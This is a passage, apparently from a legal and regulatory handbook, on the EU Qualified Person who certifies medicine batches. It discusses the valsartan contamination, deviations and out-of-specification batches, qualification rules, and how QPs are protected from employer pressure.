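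A chatbot that summarises a 300-page batch record for the QP is a harder case. The summary is just a convenience if the QP also reads the record, but if the QP reads only the summary, the chatbot does part of the review on which certification depends, and the draft would probably rule that out. Paragraph 1.7 of Annex 16 supports the same conclusion, because it allows delegation to trained personnel or third parties, and software is neither. The QP can rely on a program only as part of the quality system, which means relying on the people who tested it and control changes to it.

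### Valsartan

From about 2012 until 2018, QPs across Europe certified valsartan tablets that contained a probable human carcinogen. The tablets, which treat high blood pressure and heart failure, had passed every test in their approved specifications. The contaminated active substance came from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that supplied many tablet makers.

In November 2011 the company approved a new manufacturing process, which gave a better yield at lower cost. It used the solvent dimethylformamide and a reactive chemical, sodium azide. At the end of the reaction, the factory destroyed the leftover azide with sodium nitrite while the valsartan was still in the mixture. The solvent can contain or break down into small amounts of dimethylamine, and under acidic conditions nitrite turns dimethylamine into N-nitrosodimethylamine, or NDMA. Chemists had known this type of reaction for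 decades, but neither the company nor the regulators who assessed the process recognised that it could happen here.

Routine tests could not have been expected to find the NDMA. Laboratories checked valsartan for related impurities with methods that generally do not report anything below 0.05 per cent, or 500 parts per million. Affected valsartan contained roughly 60 parts per million of NDMA on average, which was far below that threshold but about 200 times the limit of 0.3 parts per million that regulators later set for the highest daily dose.

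In June 2018 a customer complained about an unidentified peak in a test for leftover solvents. The company identified the substance as NDMA and informed the authorities. The European Medicines Agency announced a review on 5 July. According to press reports that month, the first wave of recalls covered about 2,300 batches in 22 countries, including Germany, Ireland, Belgium and Canada. Recalls in the United States followed within days. Investigators later found NDMA or a related impurity in valsartan from other manufacturers and in several similar medicines.

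In early 2019, the European Medicines Agency estimated that if 100,000 people had taken the highest dose of the company's valsartan every day for six years, NDMA might cause 22 extra cases of cancer over their lifetimes. The figure is a cautious extrapolation, largely from animal data.

The certificates may have been wrong about GMP compliance, although the tablets met the specifications in their marketing authorisations. After an inspection in September 2018, European authorities found that the Chinese factory's valsartan production did not comply with GMP. That November, the US Food and Drug Administration sent the company a warning letter criticising it for failing to assess whether the new process could form such impurities. A QP in Europe with a favourable audit report had little reason to suspect these problems.

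The best time to catch the problem was when the process changed. Paragraph 1.7 now makes the QP responsible for ensuring that someone has evaluated the impact of any manufacturing change. A chemist who saw the full process might have asked about the nitrite. But suppliers often file the details of their process directly with regulators to protect trade secrets, so the tablet maker's chemists may never see them.

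More checking of the same kind would not have helped. The import analysis required by Article 51 uses the tests in the marketing authorisation, so a second laboratory would also have missed the NDMA. Comparing batches would not have revealed it either, because the approved process itself produced the contamination in batch after batch, and certification catches batches that differ from the approved product.

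Fixing the problem meant changing the specification and the manufacturing process. In 2019 regulators set strict limits for these impurities in valsartan and related medicines and gave companies two years to change their processes. That September the European Medicines Agency asked the makers of all medicines with chemically synthesised active substances to check their products for the same family of impurities.

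## What a QP may do when a batch departs from the rules

A busy medicines factory records deviations every week, such as wrong machine settings, power cuts, and lorries breaking down in hot weather. Requiring QPs to reject every affected batch would waste a lot of good medicine, but the marketing authorisation would have little force if they could accept any deviation they thought harmless.

Section 3 of Annex 16 allows a QP to certify a batch despite an unexpected deviation from GMP, the authorised process or the authorised test methods, as long as the ingredients, the packaging materials and the medicine itself all meet their registered specifications. The company must investigate the deviation thoroughly and correct its root cause. The QP may certify the batch only if the company has assessed the risk and concluded that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. The company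 must also consider adding the batch to its continuing stability tests.

Regulators had issued papers on "QP discretion" since 2006, according to *EU-GMP*, a trade report on the 2013 draft of the annex. But the British MHRA's *Handling of unexpected deviations* (2016) says that QPs applied the later guidance inconsistently and that its status was in doubt.

### What counts as unexpected

A deviation is unexpected only until someone discovers it. If the company has made several batches with the same fault by then, the QP may consider all of them, according to the EMA. If the company keeps working that way after the discovery, it has changed its process and needs a variation, which is an approved change to the marketing authorisation. Planned departures need a variation for the same reason. Otherwise a company could replace its authorised process one deviation at a time, without the regulator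 assessing the new one.

The MHRA gives the example of a medicine labelled for storage below 25°C that reached 29°C for three days on its way to the EU. Earlier studies had shown that it remained stable for three months at 30°C. A QP could accept the higher temperature if the company had designed the shipment to stay below 25°C and something went wrong. If nobody had controlled the temperature, the warm journey was foreseeable, and the company could not routinely use the same stability data to justify it.

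The rule does not cover poor administration either. The EMA excludes deviations that occur because the marketing authorisation holder failed to tell the factory about a change to the authorisation.

Regulators have disagreed about failed tests during manufacture. In 2016 the MHRA said the rule did not cover a batch that failed any registered in-process specification. The EMA allows the QP to accept some of these failures if a risk assessment confirms that they do not affect the process or the product. But for biological medicines, its *Questions and answers for biological medicinal products* requires a company to reject a batch if the unprocessed bulk fails a safety-critical test, such as the one for mycoplasma (bacteria that can contaminate cell cultures).

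### A batch mixed for too short a time

Suppose the authorisation for the blood-pressure tablet specifies 20 minutes of mixing, but an operator enters 16 by mistake. The finished tablets pass every test.

The test results alone aren't enough to decide whether to certify the batch. Short mixing can leave some tablets with too much active substance and others with too little, and the routine uniformity test usually starts with only ten tablets. The QP could ask the laboratory to test many more, taken from the beginning, middle and end of the pressing run. If development studies show that the powder is already uniform after 12 minutes, the case for certifying is strong.

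The QP may then certify the batch, hold it until better evidence arrives, or refuse to certify it. Annex 16 never obliges a QP to accept a deviation.

If the investigators cannot explain the short mixing time, the MHRA considers that the QP cannot certify the batch under this rule. Chapter 1 of the GMP guidelines is less strict about investigations in general. It tells investigators who cannot establish the true cause to consider identifying and addressing the most likely one. A cautious QP would want the regulator's view before relying on Chapter 1.

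The QP may certify the batch while the deviation is still formally open, but only if the company has already documented its assessment of the impact, as the Irish inspector O'Sullivan explained in *Question & Answers* (2026). If the permanent fix will take months, the company needs a temporary one for the batches it makes in the meantime. Here, a second operator could check the mixing time until engineers have reprogrammed the machine.

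If a deviation meets all the Annex 16 conditions, the company does not have to report it to the regulator. A reader of the batch certificate would not learn about it either, because the model certificate has no space for exceptions. The MHRA therefore considers it essential that the company record which batches its QPs have certified in this way, so that other QPs in the supply chain can find out.

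If the company later decides that 16 minutes works just as well and would save time, it must apply for a variation.

### A batch that fails its specification

Now suppose that the mixing went perfectly, but the tablets contain on average 94.2 per cent of the labelled amount of active substance. The authorised range is 95 to 105 per cent, the widest that EU rules normally allow at the time of manufacture. A patient would almost certainly notice no difference, but the QP cannot certify the batch, even with a favourable risk assessment.

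The laboratory must first establish whether a failed test result is correct. If it can show that the analyst diluted the sample wrongly, it may invalidate the result, record the reason and repeat the test. Without evidence of an error, it must not keep testing until a sample passes.

If the result stands, the company must reject the batch and will usually destroy it. Chapter 5 of the GMP guidelines permits reprocessing in exceptional cases, but only if the company follows a defined and authorised procedure and the final product meets its specifications with no loss of quality. The QP would then have to assess the reprocessed batch before certifying it. The company could ask the regulator to approve a wider range, but it would have to justify that range for all future batches as well.

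The QP cannot release these tablets, even though they fall short by only 0.8 percentage points, because the regulator has already decided how far short the product may fall. The mixing case is different because the QP there only has to decide whether an error affected the product.

### Cell and gene therapies that fail a test

Some patients would lose their treatment if the QP rejected the batch. Companies make some cancer therapies from a patient's own immune cells, so the whole batch is one dose for one person. If too few cells survive manufacture, the dose fails its specification, and the patient may be too ill to donate more cells or wait for another attempt. The failure may also be due to the patient's cells rather than a mistake at the factory.

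The European Commission's separate GMP guidelines for advanced therapies make an exception for products made of cells or tissues. The manufacturer may supply a product that fails its specification if the patient needs it to avoid "an immediate significant hazard", given the alternatives and the consequences of going without. The treating doctor must request the product. The manufacturer gives the doctor its evaluation of the risks, states that it is supplying the product at the doctor's request, and records the doctor's acceptance.

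The EMA's *Questions and answers on the use of out-of-specification batches* (2026) makes clear that the QP still cannot certify the batch but must ensure that staff have carried out the usual checks on it. The manufacturer, importer or marketing authorisation holder should inform the supervising authority within 48 hours of supply. Every six months, the marketing authorisation holder must also send the EMA a review comparing the failed batches that patients received with batches that met the specifications. A rising number of failures could mean that the process has deteriorated or that the limits are unrealistic.

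The doctor decides whether this patient should have the product, and the companies remain responsible for manufacture, investigation and safety monitoring. The patient must be told about the failure, but the EMA stresses that an information document cannot transfer responsibility to the patient or release the companies from theirs. In a clinical trial, the manufacturer immediately notifies the sponsor, who informs the authority.

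A failed product can also reach a patient before anyone knows it has failed. Some of these therapies expire before the laboratory can finish testing them, so the European Commission allows certification in stages. The QP makes an initial certification based on the available results, which permits treatment, and a final one when the remaining results arrive. The manufacturer needs a written procedure for contacting the clinic if a later result is bad.

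### Shortages and emergencies

A shortage does not give the QP wider powers, but if the authorities confirm that they need to avoid a disruption in supply, the EMA lets a QP consider further batches with a known deviation while the company works on a remedy. The QP must still find the deviation's effect negligible. In the mixing example, this could cover tablets that the company had to keep making on the faulty machine, but not the tablets at 94.2 per cent.

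Governments can go further, because Article 5(2) of the 2001 Directive allows a member state to authorise the temporary distribution of an unauthorised medicine in response to the spread of disease, toxins, chemical agents or radiation. If an authority recommends or requires the medicine's use, Article 5(3) obliges member states to protect marketing authorisation holders, manufacturers and health professionals from civil and administrative liability for the consequences. Article 5(3) does not list QPs separately, and liability for defective products remains. The Council of the EU kept the emergency exemption in the compromise text of the New Directive.

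Under Article 117 of the 2001 Directive, the authority also decides whether patients who already take a medicine it has prohibited or withdrawn may, in exceptional circumstances, continue to receive it for a transitional period.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the European authorities mostly relaxed how companies showed compliance. RAPS's *EMA explains GMP and GDP flexibilities amid COVID* reports that companies could start using storage and distribution equipment after less testing if they monitored it enough afterwards to compensate. They could also change their arrangements for audits, training and documentation. RAPS's *EMA Q&A explains regulatory expectations for drugs* describes another measure, the exceptional change management process, through which companies could get help finding alternative sources of materials. The trade report *COVID-19* notes that member states that already had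 their own legal tools for such emergencies had to use them before applying parts of these measures.

The MHRA's *Exceptional GMP flexibilities for medicines imported from third countries* relaxed UK import testing. It told QPs to continue retesting whenever possible, but a QP who concluded that certain tests would cause delays and shortages could rely more on evidence from third parties, such as audits of the foreign factory. Patients might therefore receive a medicine that had undergone fewer checks, though not one known to be defective.

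### What happens after a refusal

If a QP refuses to certify, the batch stays in quarantine. The refusal may last only until a missing report arrives, or it may lead the company to reject the batch. Neither the 2001 Directive nor Annex 16 contains a procedure for resolving disagreements between the QP and the company.

Neither text prohibits another QP from certifying the same batch. The EMA confirms that a site may have several QPs who can certify on the manufacturer's behalf. The second QP must meet the same conditions as the first, and national law or the company's own procedures may add further conditions.

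Sometimes it is proper to ask a second QP about a batch that the first was unwilling to certify. The first QP may have little experience of sterile products, or new test results may have removed the original doubt. But a company could also be looking for someone more willing to sign. The second QP would take overall responsibility for the batch, and would be unwise to accept it without reading the first QP's reasons. A second QP has no more power than the first to certify a batch that fails a registered specification.

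Under Annex 16, the company has no general duty to tell the regulator that a QP refused to certify a batch. It must report a QP's unexpected replacement, but if both QPs keep their jobs, inspectors may discover the disagreement only when they read the file. A duty to record every refusal, with reasons, would make such disagreements easier to detect.

A QP's refusal is harder to bypass at an EU site that does only part of the manufacturing, because the QP who certifies the finished medicine cannot give that site's confirmation.

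### Defects discovered after release

The QP stays involved after certifying a batch. Suppose a pharmacist finds tablets of the wrong strength in a box from a batch that the QP certified last month. Under Chapter 8 of the GMP guidelines, the company must make trained staff responsible for investigating and deciding what to do. If the certifying QP is not among them, they must formally tell the QP about the investigation and any recall in good time. The QP can then explain the original decision and consider whether other batches have the same fault.

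The company should notify the authority responsible for the factory or importer and the authority in every European market that received the batch. According to the EMA, it should normally do so within one working day of confirming that the defect needs reporting, without waiting for the investigation to finish. It should notify them before taking action on the market, unless the danger to patients requires immediate action. The marketing authorisation holder and the site that certified the batch normally take the lead.

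Whether the company needs to recall a batch depends partly on where the boxes are. A certified batch is on the market once it is available for sale in a wholesaler's stock system, and the company must then notify the authorities of any proposed recall. If the company can account for every box without issuing a recall notice, the authority may agree that no public announcement is needed.

EU law generally places these reporting duties on companies, although national law may add personal duties for QPs. The New Directive will create a personal duty for QPs in decentralised manufacturing. Article 148(10) of the Council of the EU's compromise text requires both the marketing authorisation holder and the central site's QP to inform the authorities without undue delay of any situation that affects the quality or safety of medicines made or tested at a decentralised site.

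### Is the role box-ticking?

Because the limits are fixed, QPs can be accused of merely ticking boxes. A QP must reject harmless tablets at 94.2 per cent, yet QPs certified contaminated valsartan that had passed every listed test. If QPs only compared results with limits, a clerk or a computer program could do the job.

But the limits also protect the QP. A QP who could accept failed batches would have to defend the standard each time, often against a sales manager who is short of stock. With a fixed specification, the QP can reply that the law does not allow the release. If a patient is later harmed, the QP also doesn't have to defend their own judgment about how much active substance is enough.

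The charge is fair for specification failures but much weaker for deviations. No checklist can settle whether ten tablets are enough to rule out uneven mixing, or whether an investigation has gone far enough. *To certify or not to certify*, a 2020 course notice for QPs, warns that the flexibility "puts a lot of responsibility on the QPs" and that there will always be borderline cases.

QPs seem to want some discretion, but to consult the authorities before using it. The *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* asked members what they would do if inspectors had declared a site in the supply chain non-compliant with GMP. To avoid a shortage, 44 per cent of respondents would be prepared to certify a batch, and 60 per cent would do so for a critical medicine, defined as one that treats a serious condition and has no appropriate alternative. More than 90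 per cent thought they would need to contact the authorities first. Only 413 of nearly 1,800 members replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

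## Who may become a QP, and how QPs are trained and registered

A QP deciding whether 16 minutes of mixing was long enough needs to know how powders behave, what a laboratory result can prove and how a factory normally runs. Article 49 of the 2001 Directive therefore requires a scientific degree and practical experience. It does not require an examination in QP work, and it lets member states decide how to check candidates and whether to keep a register.

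### The degree

A QP must have completed at least four years of university study, or a course that the member state recognises as equivalent. EU law lists six disciplines for this study: pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, and biology.

Three and a half years of study are enough if the graduate then trains for at least a year, including at least six months in a pharmacy open to the public, and passes a university-level examination. Where a state has both a three-year and a four-year course and treats the two qualifications as equivalent, the three-year course is also enough, though the graduate apparently still needs the year of training.

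The course must also cover 12 subjects:

- experimental physics;
- general and inorganic, organic, analytical and pharmaceutical chemistry, which count as four subjects;
- biochemistry, physiology and microbiology;
- pharmacology and toxicology;
- pharmaceutical technology, which deals with turning a substance into a usable medicine;
- pharmacognosy, the study of active substances from plants and animals.

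Few degrees outside pharmacy cover all of these subjects. Many chemists have never studied pharmacology, and most doctors know little about pressing tablets. Article 49 therefore requires the competent authority to ensure that the candidate provides evidence of adequate knowledge of them. It does not specify the evidence, so a state could accept a postgraduate course or set its own test.

This helps people with gaps in a degree from a listed discipline, but it doesn't clearly help people whose discipline isn't listed. For example, a vet can qualify by filling the gaps in a veterinary degree, but a chemical engineer who designed a tablet factory may be ineligible to certify its batches.

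### Two years of experience

Article 49 also requires the candidate to have at least two years' practical experience in one or more companies authorised to make medicines. The work must be in qualitative analysis of medicines, quantitative analysis of active substances, and the testing and checking needed to ensure quality. A state may reduce the minimum to one year if the candidate's university course lasted at least five years, and to six months if it lasted at least six.

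Read literally, the article is mostly about laboratory work and would exclude a production manager who has run packing lines for 20 years but never analysed a sample.

States differ in how literally they read the experience requirement, according to the ECA Foundation's *EQPA Code of Practice for QPs* (2024), an industry guide whose national annex draws on reports from QPs and inspectors. France and Germany count only experience related to the quality control laboratory. Poland requires some laboratory experience. Finland accepts work in manufacturing or quality assurance instead, and Sweden accepts experience in production.

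The same guide reports that Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands do not require experience with an authorised manufacturer, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 49. Most of the guide's entries date from February 2023 and describe practice as the contributors knew it, so a candidate should check with the national authority before relying on them.

### People already in post

When the rules began in the 1970s, some people were already doing the job without the required degree or experience. Article 50 of the 2001 Directive lets them continue. Since a 2004 amendment, this right has applied throughout the Community, not just in the state where they worked.

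A second provision covers people who began a scientific degree before 21 May 1975, in a discipline that their own state accepted for the role. They can qualify in that state if they spent at least two years before 21 May 1985 supervising production, or analysing and testing medicines under a QP's direct authority. Those who gained this experience before 21 May 1965 need another year of it immediately before taking up the role.

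Almost all of these people must have retired by now. The provisions meant that companies did not have to dismiss experienced staff when the law changed, but they also let some people certify medicines for decades without the standard qualifications.

### Who checks the qualifications

Under the 2001 Directive, the authority checks the QP's details when a company applies for its manufacturing authorisation. It may ask for more information about the QP, which pauses the 90-day limit for deciding on the application until the company answers. A company that later plans to change its QP must notify the authority beforehand. The directive gives the authority 30 days, extendable to 90, to decide on changes to premises or products, but sets no time limit for a change of QP.

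Some states go further and assess the person separately from the company. Belgium's medicines regulator, the AFMPS, approves QPs under a royal decree of 2006. Applicants send it their degree and an original internship certificate, signed at the company where they trained. If the degree is foreign, the Flemish or French-speaking community's authority must approve it first. The regulator adds successful applicants to a national register. The ECA Foundation notes that the regulator recognises only one QP for each manufacturing authorisation and treats any others as deputies.

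Italy also has a national register. Its authorities assess a candidate's education and experience and issue a certificate with no expiry date. The QP stays on the register after leaving a company. In Malta, candidates pay €116.47 for an eligibility assessment, according to the Malta Medicines Authority's *Qualified Persons*.

In Germany, a manufacturer nominates the QP and the local inspectorate approves the nomination. A QP who resigns can no longer act as one unless another manufacturer nominates them, even though they still have the degree and experience. Ireland and Sweden also work this way.

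Under German law, two years of experience in analysis and testing are enough for a QP for ordinary tablets, but difficult products require longer or more specialised experience. A QP for medicines made from blood plasma needs three years in manufacture or control at a plasma company, plus six months in transfusion medicine or a related field such as microbiology. Radioactive medicines require three years in nuclear medicine or radiopharmaceutical chemistry, and gene therapies require two years in a relevant medical field.

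France has the narrowest entry requirements, because only a pharmacist can be the *pharmacien responsable* (responsible pharmacist), who also has management powers that most QPs elsewhere lack. Each authorisation holder can appoint only one, supported by deputies. Germany accepts pharmacists on the basis of their state examination and also admits graduates in the other listed sciences who can show that they studied the required subjects.

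Article 49 may no longer permit such additions. It originally required states to ensure that QPs met the "minimum conditions" of qualification, which left room for stricter national rules. In 2004 the European Parliament and the Council deleted the word "minimum". A lawyer could argue that states then lost the right to demand more, but the French and German requirements have survived.

As a result, QPs cannot move between countries as easily as the medicines they certify. A German QP who wants to work in Belgium must apply to the Belgian regulator, and the first step is to have their degree recognised.

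### Assessment by professional bodies in the United Kingdom

Under the British rules, which are no longer EU law, candidates need a similar degree and experience but must also convince a panel of experienced assessors that they could do the job.

The professional bodies for pharmacists, biologists and chemists run the assessment together. A candidate must belong to one of them and find a sponsor, normally a practising QP who knows their work. The candidate submits a detailed account of their education and experience before a panel interviews them. The panel can describe a failed test or a doubtful supplier and ask what the candidate would do about the batch. A candidate who has memorised the regulations but cannot reach a decision is likely to fail.

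The three bodies publish a study guide that sets out what candidates must know. All candidates need a thorough knowledge of medicines law, the QP's professional duties and quality systems. The guide also covers formulation, microbiology, analysis, packaging, active substances, trial medicines and statistics. Passing makes a person eligible, but the regulator decides whether to accept them as a QP on a particular company's licence.

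The interview tests judgement, which a degree certificate cannot show. Candidates often prepare for several years alongside a full-time job, and they need senior QPs willing to sponsor and assess them. No published comparison shows whether QPs who passed such an interview make fewer mistakes than those who qualified on documents alone.

### What the New Directive changes

The New Directive moves the qualification rules into Annex III. The table follows the compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026. Lawyers normally tidy such a text before publication, so the wording and numbering may differ slightly in the Official Journal.

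| | 2001 Directive | New Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplines | Six, from pharmacy to biology | The same six, plus biomedical engineering, biotechnology and chemical engineering |
| Compulsory subjects | 12 | 11, without pharmacognosy |
| Content of experience | Analysis, testing and checking | Manufacture, testing, supply chains, GMP, quality systems, regulatory processes and the contents of the authorisation dossier |
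| Length of experience | Two years | Two years full-time, or the part-time equivalent |
| Possible reduction | One year, or 18 months after a six-year course | One year, after a course of at least five years |
| Product experience | No specific rule | The manufacturing authorisation holder and the QP must both ensure that it suits the products |
| Residence | No specific rule | The QP must live and work in the EU |

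The new description of experience is probably the most useful change. QPs spend much of their day on supplier audits, deviations and agreements with other sites, none of which appears in Article 49. The production manager with 20 years on the packing lines could now count that time, but would still have to learn how the laboratory works and what the company promised in its marketing authorisation. States that accept only laboratory experience will have to change their rules.

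Six months in industry will no longer be enough to qualify. A candidate who works half-time can qualify after four years. Experience in an organisation with no economic activity, such as a public hospital, will also count if the organisation is an authorised manufacturer. That should help hospitals that make cell therapies and want to train their own QPs.

The wider choice of degrees may help less than it seems to, because candidates must still have studied the compulsory subjects. A chemical engineer will probably need further study in physiology, pharmacology and toxicology, and a biotechnologist may need it in inorganic chemistry.

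The duty to match a QP's experience to the products brings the whole EU closer to the German approach, but unlike German law, the directive does not set required amounts of experience. It does not define, for example, how much experience with sterile injections a QP needs to certify them, so two national authorities could reach different conclusions about the same person. A company that gives a tablet specialist responsibility for a gene therapy will share the blame.

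The residence rule goes further than Annex 16, which requires a QP to certify the batch within the EU. A QP who lives in Basel, Switzerland, and commutes to a factory just over the German border appears to breach it. The compromise text requires residence, not EU citizenship. Its likely purpose is to keep the QP within reach of inspectors and courts, especially now that a QP can sign a register from a laptop. That aim is sensible, but it's less clear why the rule should exclude a commuter who is at the factory every day.

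### Is the list of subjects out of date?

Critics of the academic requirements have a fair point about the list of required subjects. Under current law a QP must have studied the chemistry of medicinal plants but need not have studied statistics, genetics, immunology or computer systems. Lawmakers last revised the 12 subjects in 2004 and changed only the entry on physics. Since then, therapies made from living cells have reached the market and software has replaced many paper records.

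Statistics is the hardest omission to defend, because QPs regularly have to judge a whole batch from a few samples, or decide whether three slightly low results are a trend or chance. The New Directive drops pharmacognosy but does not add statistics.

A better argument for keeping the requirements broad is that a QP reads reports by chemists, microbiologists and toxicologists, and has to notice when one of them has left something out. A specialist in cell culture might know the cells well but not think to ask about the solvent used to clean the equipment. Medicines also change faster than degrees, so a course built around today's products would itself look dated in 20 years.

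The valsartan contamination supports both sides to some extent. QPs across Europe had studied the organic chemistry and toxicology that explain the danger, but few if any had seen the details of the Chinese factory's process. A broad degree helps a QP only if they have the relevant facts, and no change to the syllabus would have given them those details.

On balance, it seems right to require basic chemistry, biology and pharmacology of every QP, and to leave knowledge of particular products to experience and later training. The New Directive partly does this by slightly shortening the subject list and requiring experience to match the products.

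### Training after qualification

A QP's career may last 30 years after university, but the 2001 Directive requires no further examination and sets no expiry date for eligibility. Under Annex 16, QPs should be able to prove that they have kept up their training in the product type, the production processes, technical advances and changes to GMP. Inspectors can ask to see their training records.

The annex does not set a number of training hours. This is no great loss, since a QP could meet a fixed quota just by attending conference talks, but it means the quality of training depends heavily on the employer and on how closely inspectors check it. In the United Kingdom, the professional bodies expect QPs to keep up their professional development as a condition of good practice.

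A QP's knowledge is tested hardest when a company changes its products. Suppose the Irish factory's owner buys a business that makes sterile injections and asks the tablet QP to certify them from next month. Tablets do not have to be sterile, so this QP may never have assessed a clean room or a trial run in which operators fill vials with nutrient broth to see whether microbes grow. A two-day course would teach the vocabulary, but to judge a real batch, the QP would also need to spend time in the filling area and work through past deviations with someone who understands them.

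Until then, the QP should decline, because even an eligible QP must have the detailed knowledge that Annex 16 requires. The company can hire a contract QP for the injections while its own QP learns. Most states also allow a company with several QPs to divide the products between them.

### How many QPs there are

There seems to be no reliable count of QPs in the EU. National figures would be hard to add up, because a permanent register like Italy's can include people who no longer certify anything, while a contractor in Germany may appear in the records of several companies. The European QP Association had nearly 1,800 members when it surveyed them about GMP problems, but membership is voluntary, so the total number of QPs is probably much higher.

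Evidence of a shortage is equally thin. Regulators have cited the availability of QPs as a reason to review the rules for medical gases, which suggests that some sites struggle to find one at the right time. The New Directive could make QPs for tablets easier to find by admitting more graduates and more kinds of experience. QPs for gene and cell therapies may become harder to find at first, since few people have worked with these products long enough to satisfy a strict authority.

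## What protects a QP from pressure by the employer

Most QPs work for the company whose batches they certify. The company sets their salary, judges their performance and can usually dismiss them. People in the industry still call QPs independent, which is largely true of their decisions, even though they depend on the company for their jobs.

EU law gives fairly good protection to a QP's decision on whether to certify a batch, but does little to protect the QP's job. A QP has functional independence if nobody else can make that decision for them. Organisational independence would also require that they not rely on the company for their income or career.

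Articles 48 to 52 of the 2001 Directive, which define the role, do not describe the QP as independent. Article 48(2) allows the holder of a manufacturing authorisation to act as QP, if qualified. A pharmacist who owns a small eye-drop factory can therefore certify its batches. No manager can pressure her, but she has as strong a financial reason to sign as anyone, because she loses her own money whenever she refuses a batch. This suggests that the lawmakers did not consider financial separation essential.

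An employer may put pressure on a QP without ever directly ordering them to sign. A sales director might repeatedly ask when a batch will be ready, a site manager might mention that the QP at another of the company's factories is faster, or the QP's annual bonus might depend on deliveries. Neither the directive nor Annex 16 regulates how a company pays its QP.

### What the directive gives the QP

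The QP's best protection is that only a QP can certify a batch. A manager can dismiss the QP but can't sign the register in their place. If the Irish tablet factory has only one QP, dismissing that person on Friday would stop its deliveries on Monday. The QP has less bargaining power if the factory has four other QPs or can hire a contractor within days.

Article 51 makes the QP responsible "without prejudice to his relationship with the holder of the manufacturing authorization". In EU legislation, "without prejudice to" normally means "without affecting", though the phrase could also be read as a ban on interference by the employer. On the normal reading, the employer cannot remove the QP's public duty by contract, but the employment relationship stays the same, including the employer's right to end it. The QP may lawfully refuse a batch, but Article 51 does not protect their job if they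 do.

Article 46(e) is more promising because it obliges the company to enable the QP to carry out their duties, "for example by placing at his disposal all the necessary facilities". Facilities are only an example, so a company that threatens a QP, or keeps an investigation report from them, is arguably also in breach. Under Article 118 the competent authority may suspend or revoke the manufacturing authorisation of a company that breaches Article 46. But a threat made in a private conversation would be much harder to prove than a lack of access to the records.

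Article 46(c) also requires the company to tell the regulator before a planned change of QP, and immediately if it replaces the QP unexpectedly. An inspector who hears that a QP left suddenly can call that person and ask why, which may discourage the company from dismissing a QP during a dispute.

The notice rule has gaps, though. Article 46(c) doesn't require the company to give a reason, or the regulator to approve the change or hear from the departing QP. The word "unexpectedly" isn't defined. A company that wants to remove a difficult QP could wait three months, call the removal a reorganisation and give notice of it as a planned change.

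### The separation of production from quality control

The GMP rules require some separation between production and quality control. A 2017 Commission directive on the principles of GMP requires manufacturers to put quality control under someone who has suitable qualifications and is independent of production. Chapter 2 of the GMP guidelines, on personnel, adds that the heads of production and quality control must be independent of each other. Otherwise, the manager who has to deliver 200 batches a year would also decide which test results were acceptable.

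The head of production may also be the QP, because Chapter 2 calls for a separate QP only if neither the head of production nor the head of quality control performs the QP's duties. In Croatia, according to the ECA Foundation, either head may act as the responsible person. A head of production who certifies batches is judging their own department's work, although the independent head of quality control is still responsible for the test results.

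Many companies avoid this arrangement. In the United Kingdom, where EU law no longer applies, the professional bodies' *QP Code of Practice* notes that QPs typically belong to the quality organisation. It says that ideally the QP, or the lead QP at a site with several, would also sit on the senior management team. A QP at that level hears about a new delivery target before the company promises it to a customer.

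The Commission's 2017 directive also requires companies to give QPs enough authority to carry out their responsibilities, to define their duties in job descriptions and to show the reporting lines in an organisation chart. It does not specify whom the QP should report to, so a QP can report to a site manager whose success depends on output.

### No rule against dismissal

Neither the manufacture and import part of the 2001 Directive nor Annex 16 bans employers from dismissing a QP for refusing a batch. The Commission did not propose such a ban when it rewrote the medicines code in 2023.

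EU lawmakers have written such rules for other roles. The General Data Protection Regulation requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the handling of personal data and monitors compliance. Article 38(3) forbids the organisation to instruct the officer on those tasks, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The officer may be an employee, as a QP usually is.

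The rules for statutory auditors, who check companies' accounts, address a problem even closer to the QP's. Under Article 38 of the Audit Directive of 2006, a company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, and a difference of opinion about accounting treatment or audit procedures does not count. If the auditor leaves during the term of appointment, both the company and the auditor must explain the reasons to the oversight authority. A similar rule for QPs would close most of the gaps in Article 46(c), because the regulator would hear both versions without having to ask.

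Protecting QPs in this way could harm patients by making it harder for a company to replace those who are careless, slow or out of date. A QP facing dismissal for poor work might also start refusing batches to gain protection. The auditor rule addresses much of this by barring dismissal over disagreement but still allowing it for incompetence. A tribunal would still have to decide which was the real reason, as tribunals do in many dismissal cases.

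### Whistleblower protection

General EU law fills part of the gap. The Whistleblower Directive, (EU) 2019/1937, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. Its annex lists the 2001 Directive and the rules on veterinary and trial medicines among the laws covered. The directive protects self-employed people, including contract QPs, and members of management bodies.

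To qualify for this protection, a QP must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. They may report within the company or go straight to the authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must normally set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Three months is a long time for a batch in quarantine, so a QP with an urgent concern may do better to go straight to the authority.

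The company may not retaliate, and the directive's list of prohibited reprisals includes dismissal, demotion, a negative performance assessment and early termination of a contract for services. If the QP shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was a reprisal unless the employer proves that it had properly justified grounds for its action. This presumption helps the QP a great deal, because few employers put in writing that they dismissed someone for refusing a batch.

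However, the Whistleblower Directive protects reporting, and a QP who only declines to sign may not have reported anything. Suppose the Irish QP refuses the tablets at 94.2 per cent of the labelled strength and the company destroys them. The company has broken no law, so the QP has no breach to report. If the company dismisses the QP a month later for being obstructive, the directive may not apply.

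The QP is better placed if the site manager insists on a signature. The directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur, and selling those tablets would plainly be a breach, so a QP who reports the manager's demand has a strong claim to protection. An informal complaint to a supervisor is less certain to count than a report through the official channel, and whether it counts may depend on how the member state has implemented the directive.

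Whistleblower law is weakest where the QP has most discretion, as in disputes about deviations. When an operator has mixed a batch for 16 minutes instead of 20, one QP might reasonably refuse it until the laboratory has tested more tablets, while another might reasonably certify it on the existing evidence. If the company gives the batch to the second QP, it may have complied with the law throughout. The first QP used the judgement that Annex 16 demands, but would struggle to describe the result as a breach.

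### Dismissal law in Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom

National employment law can protect a QP who has not reported anything. In Germany, an employer with more than ten employees generally needs a recognised reason to dismiss someone who has worked there for over six months. Refusing to break medicines law is not such a reason. The German Civil Code also prohibits employers from punishing employees for lawfully exercising their rights. A QP who refused to certify a batch outside its specification should have a strong case.

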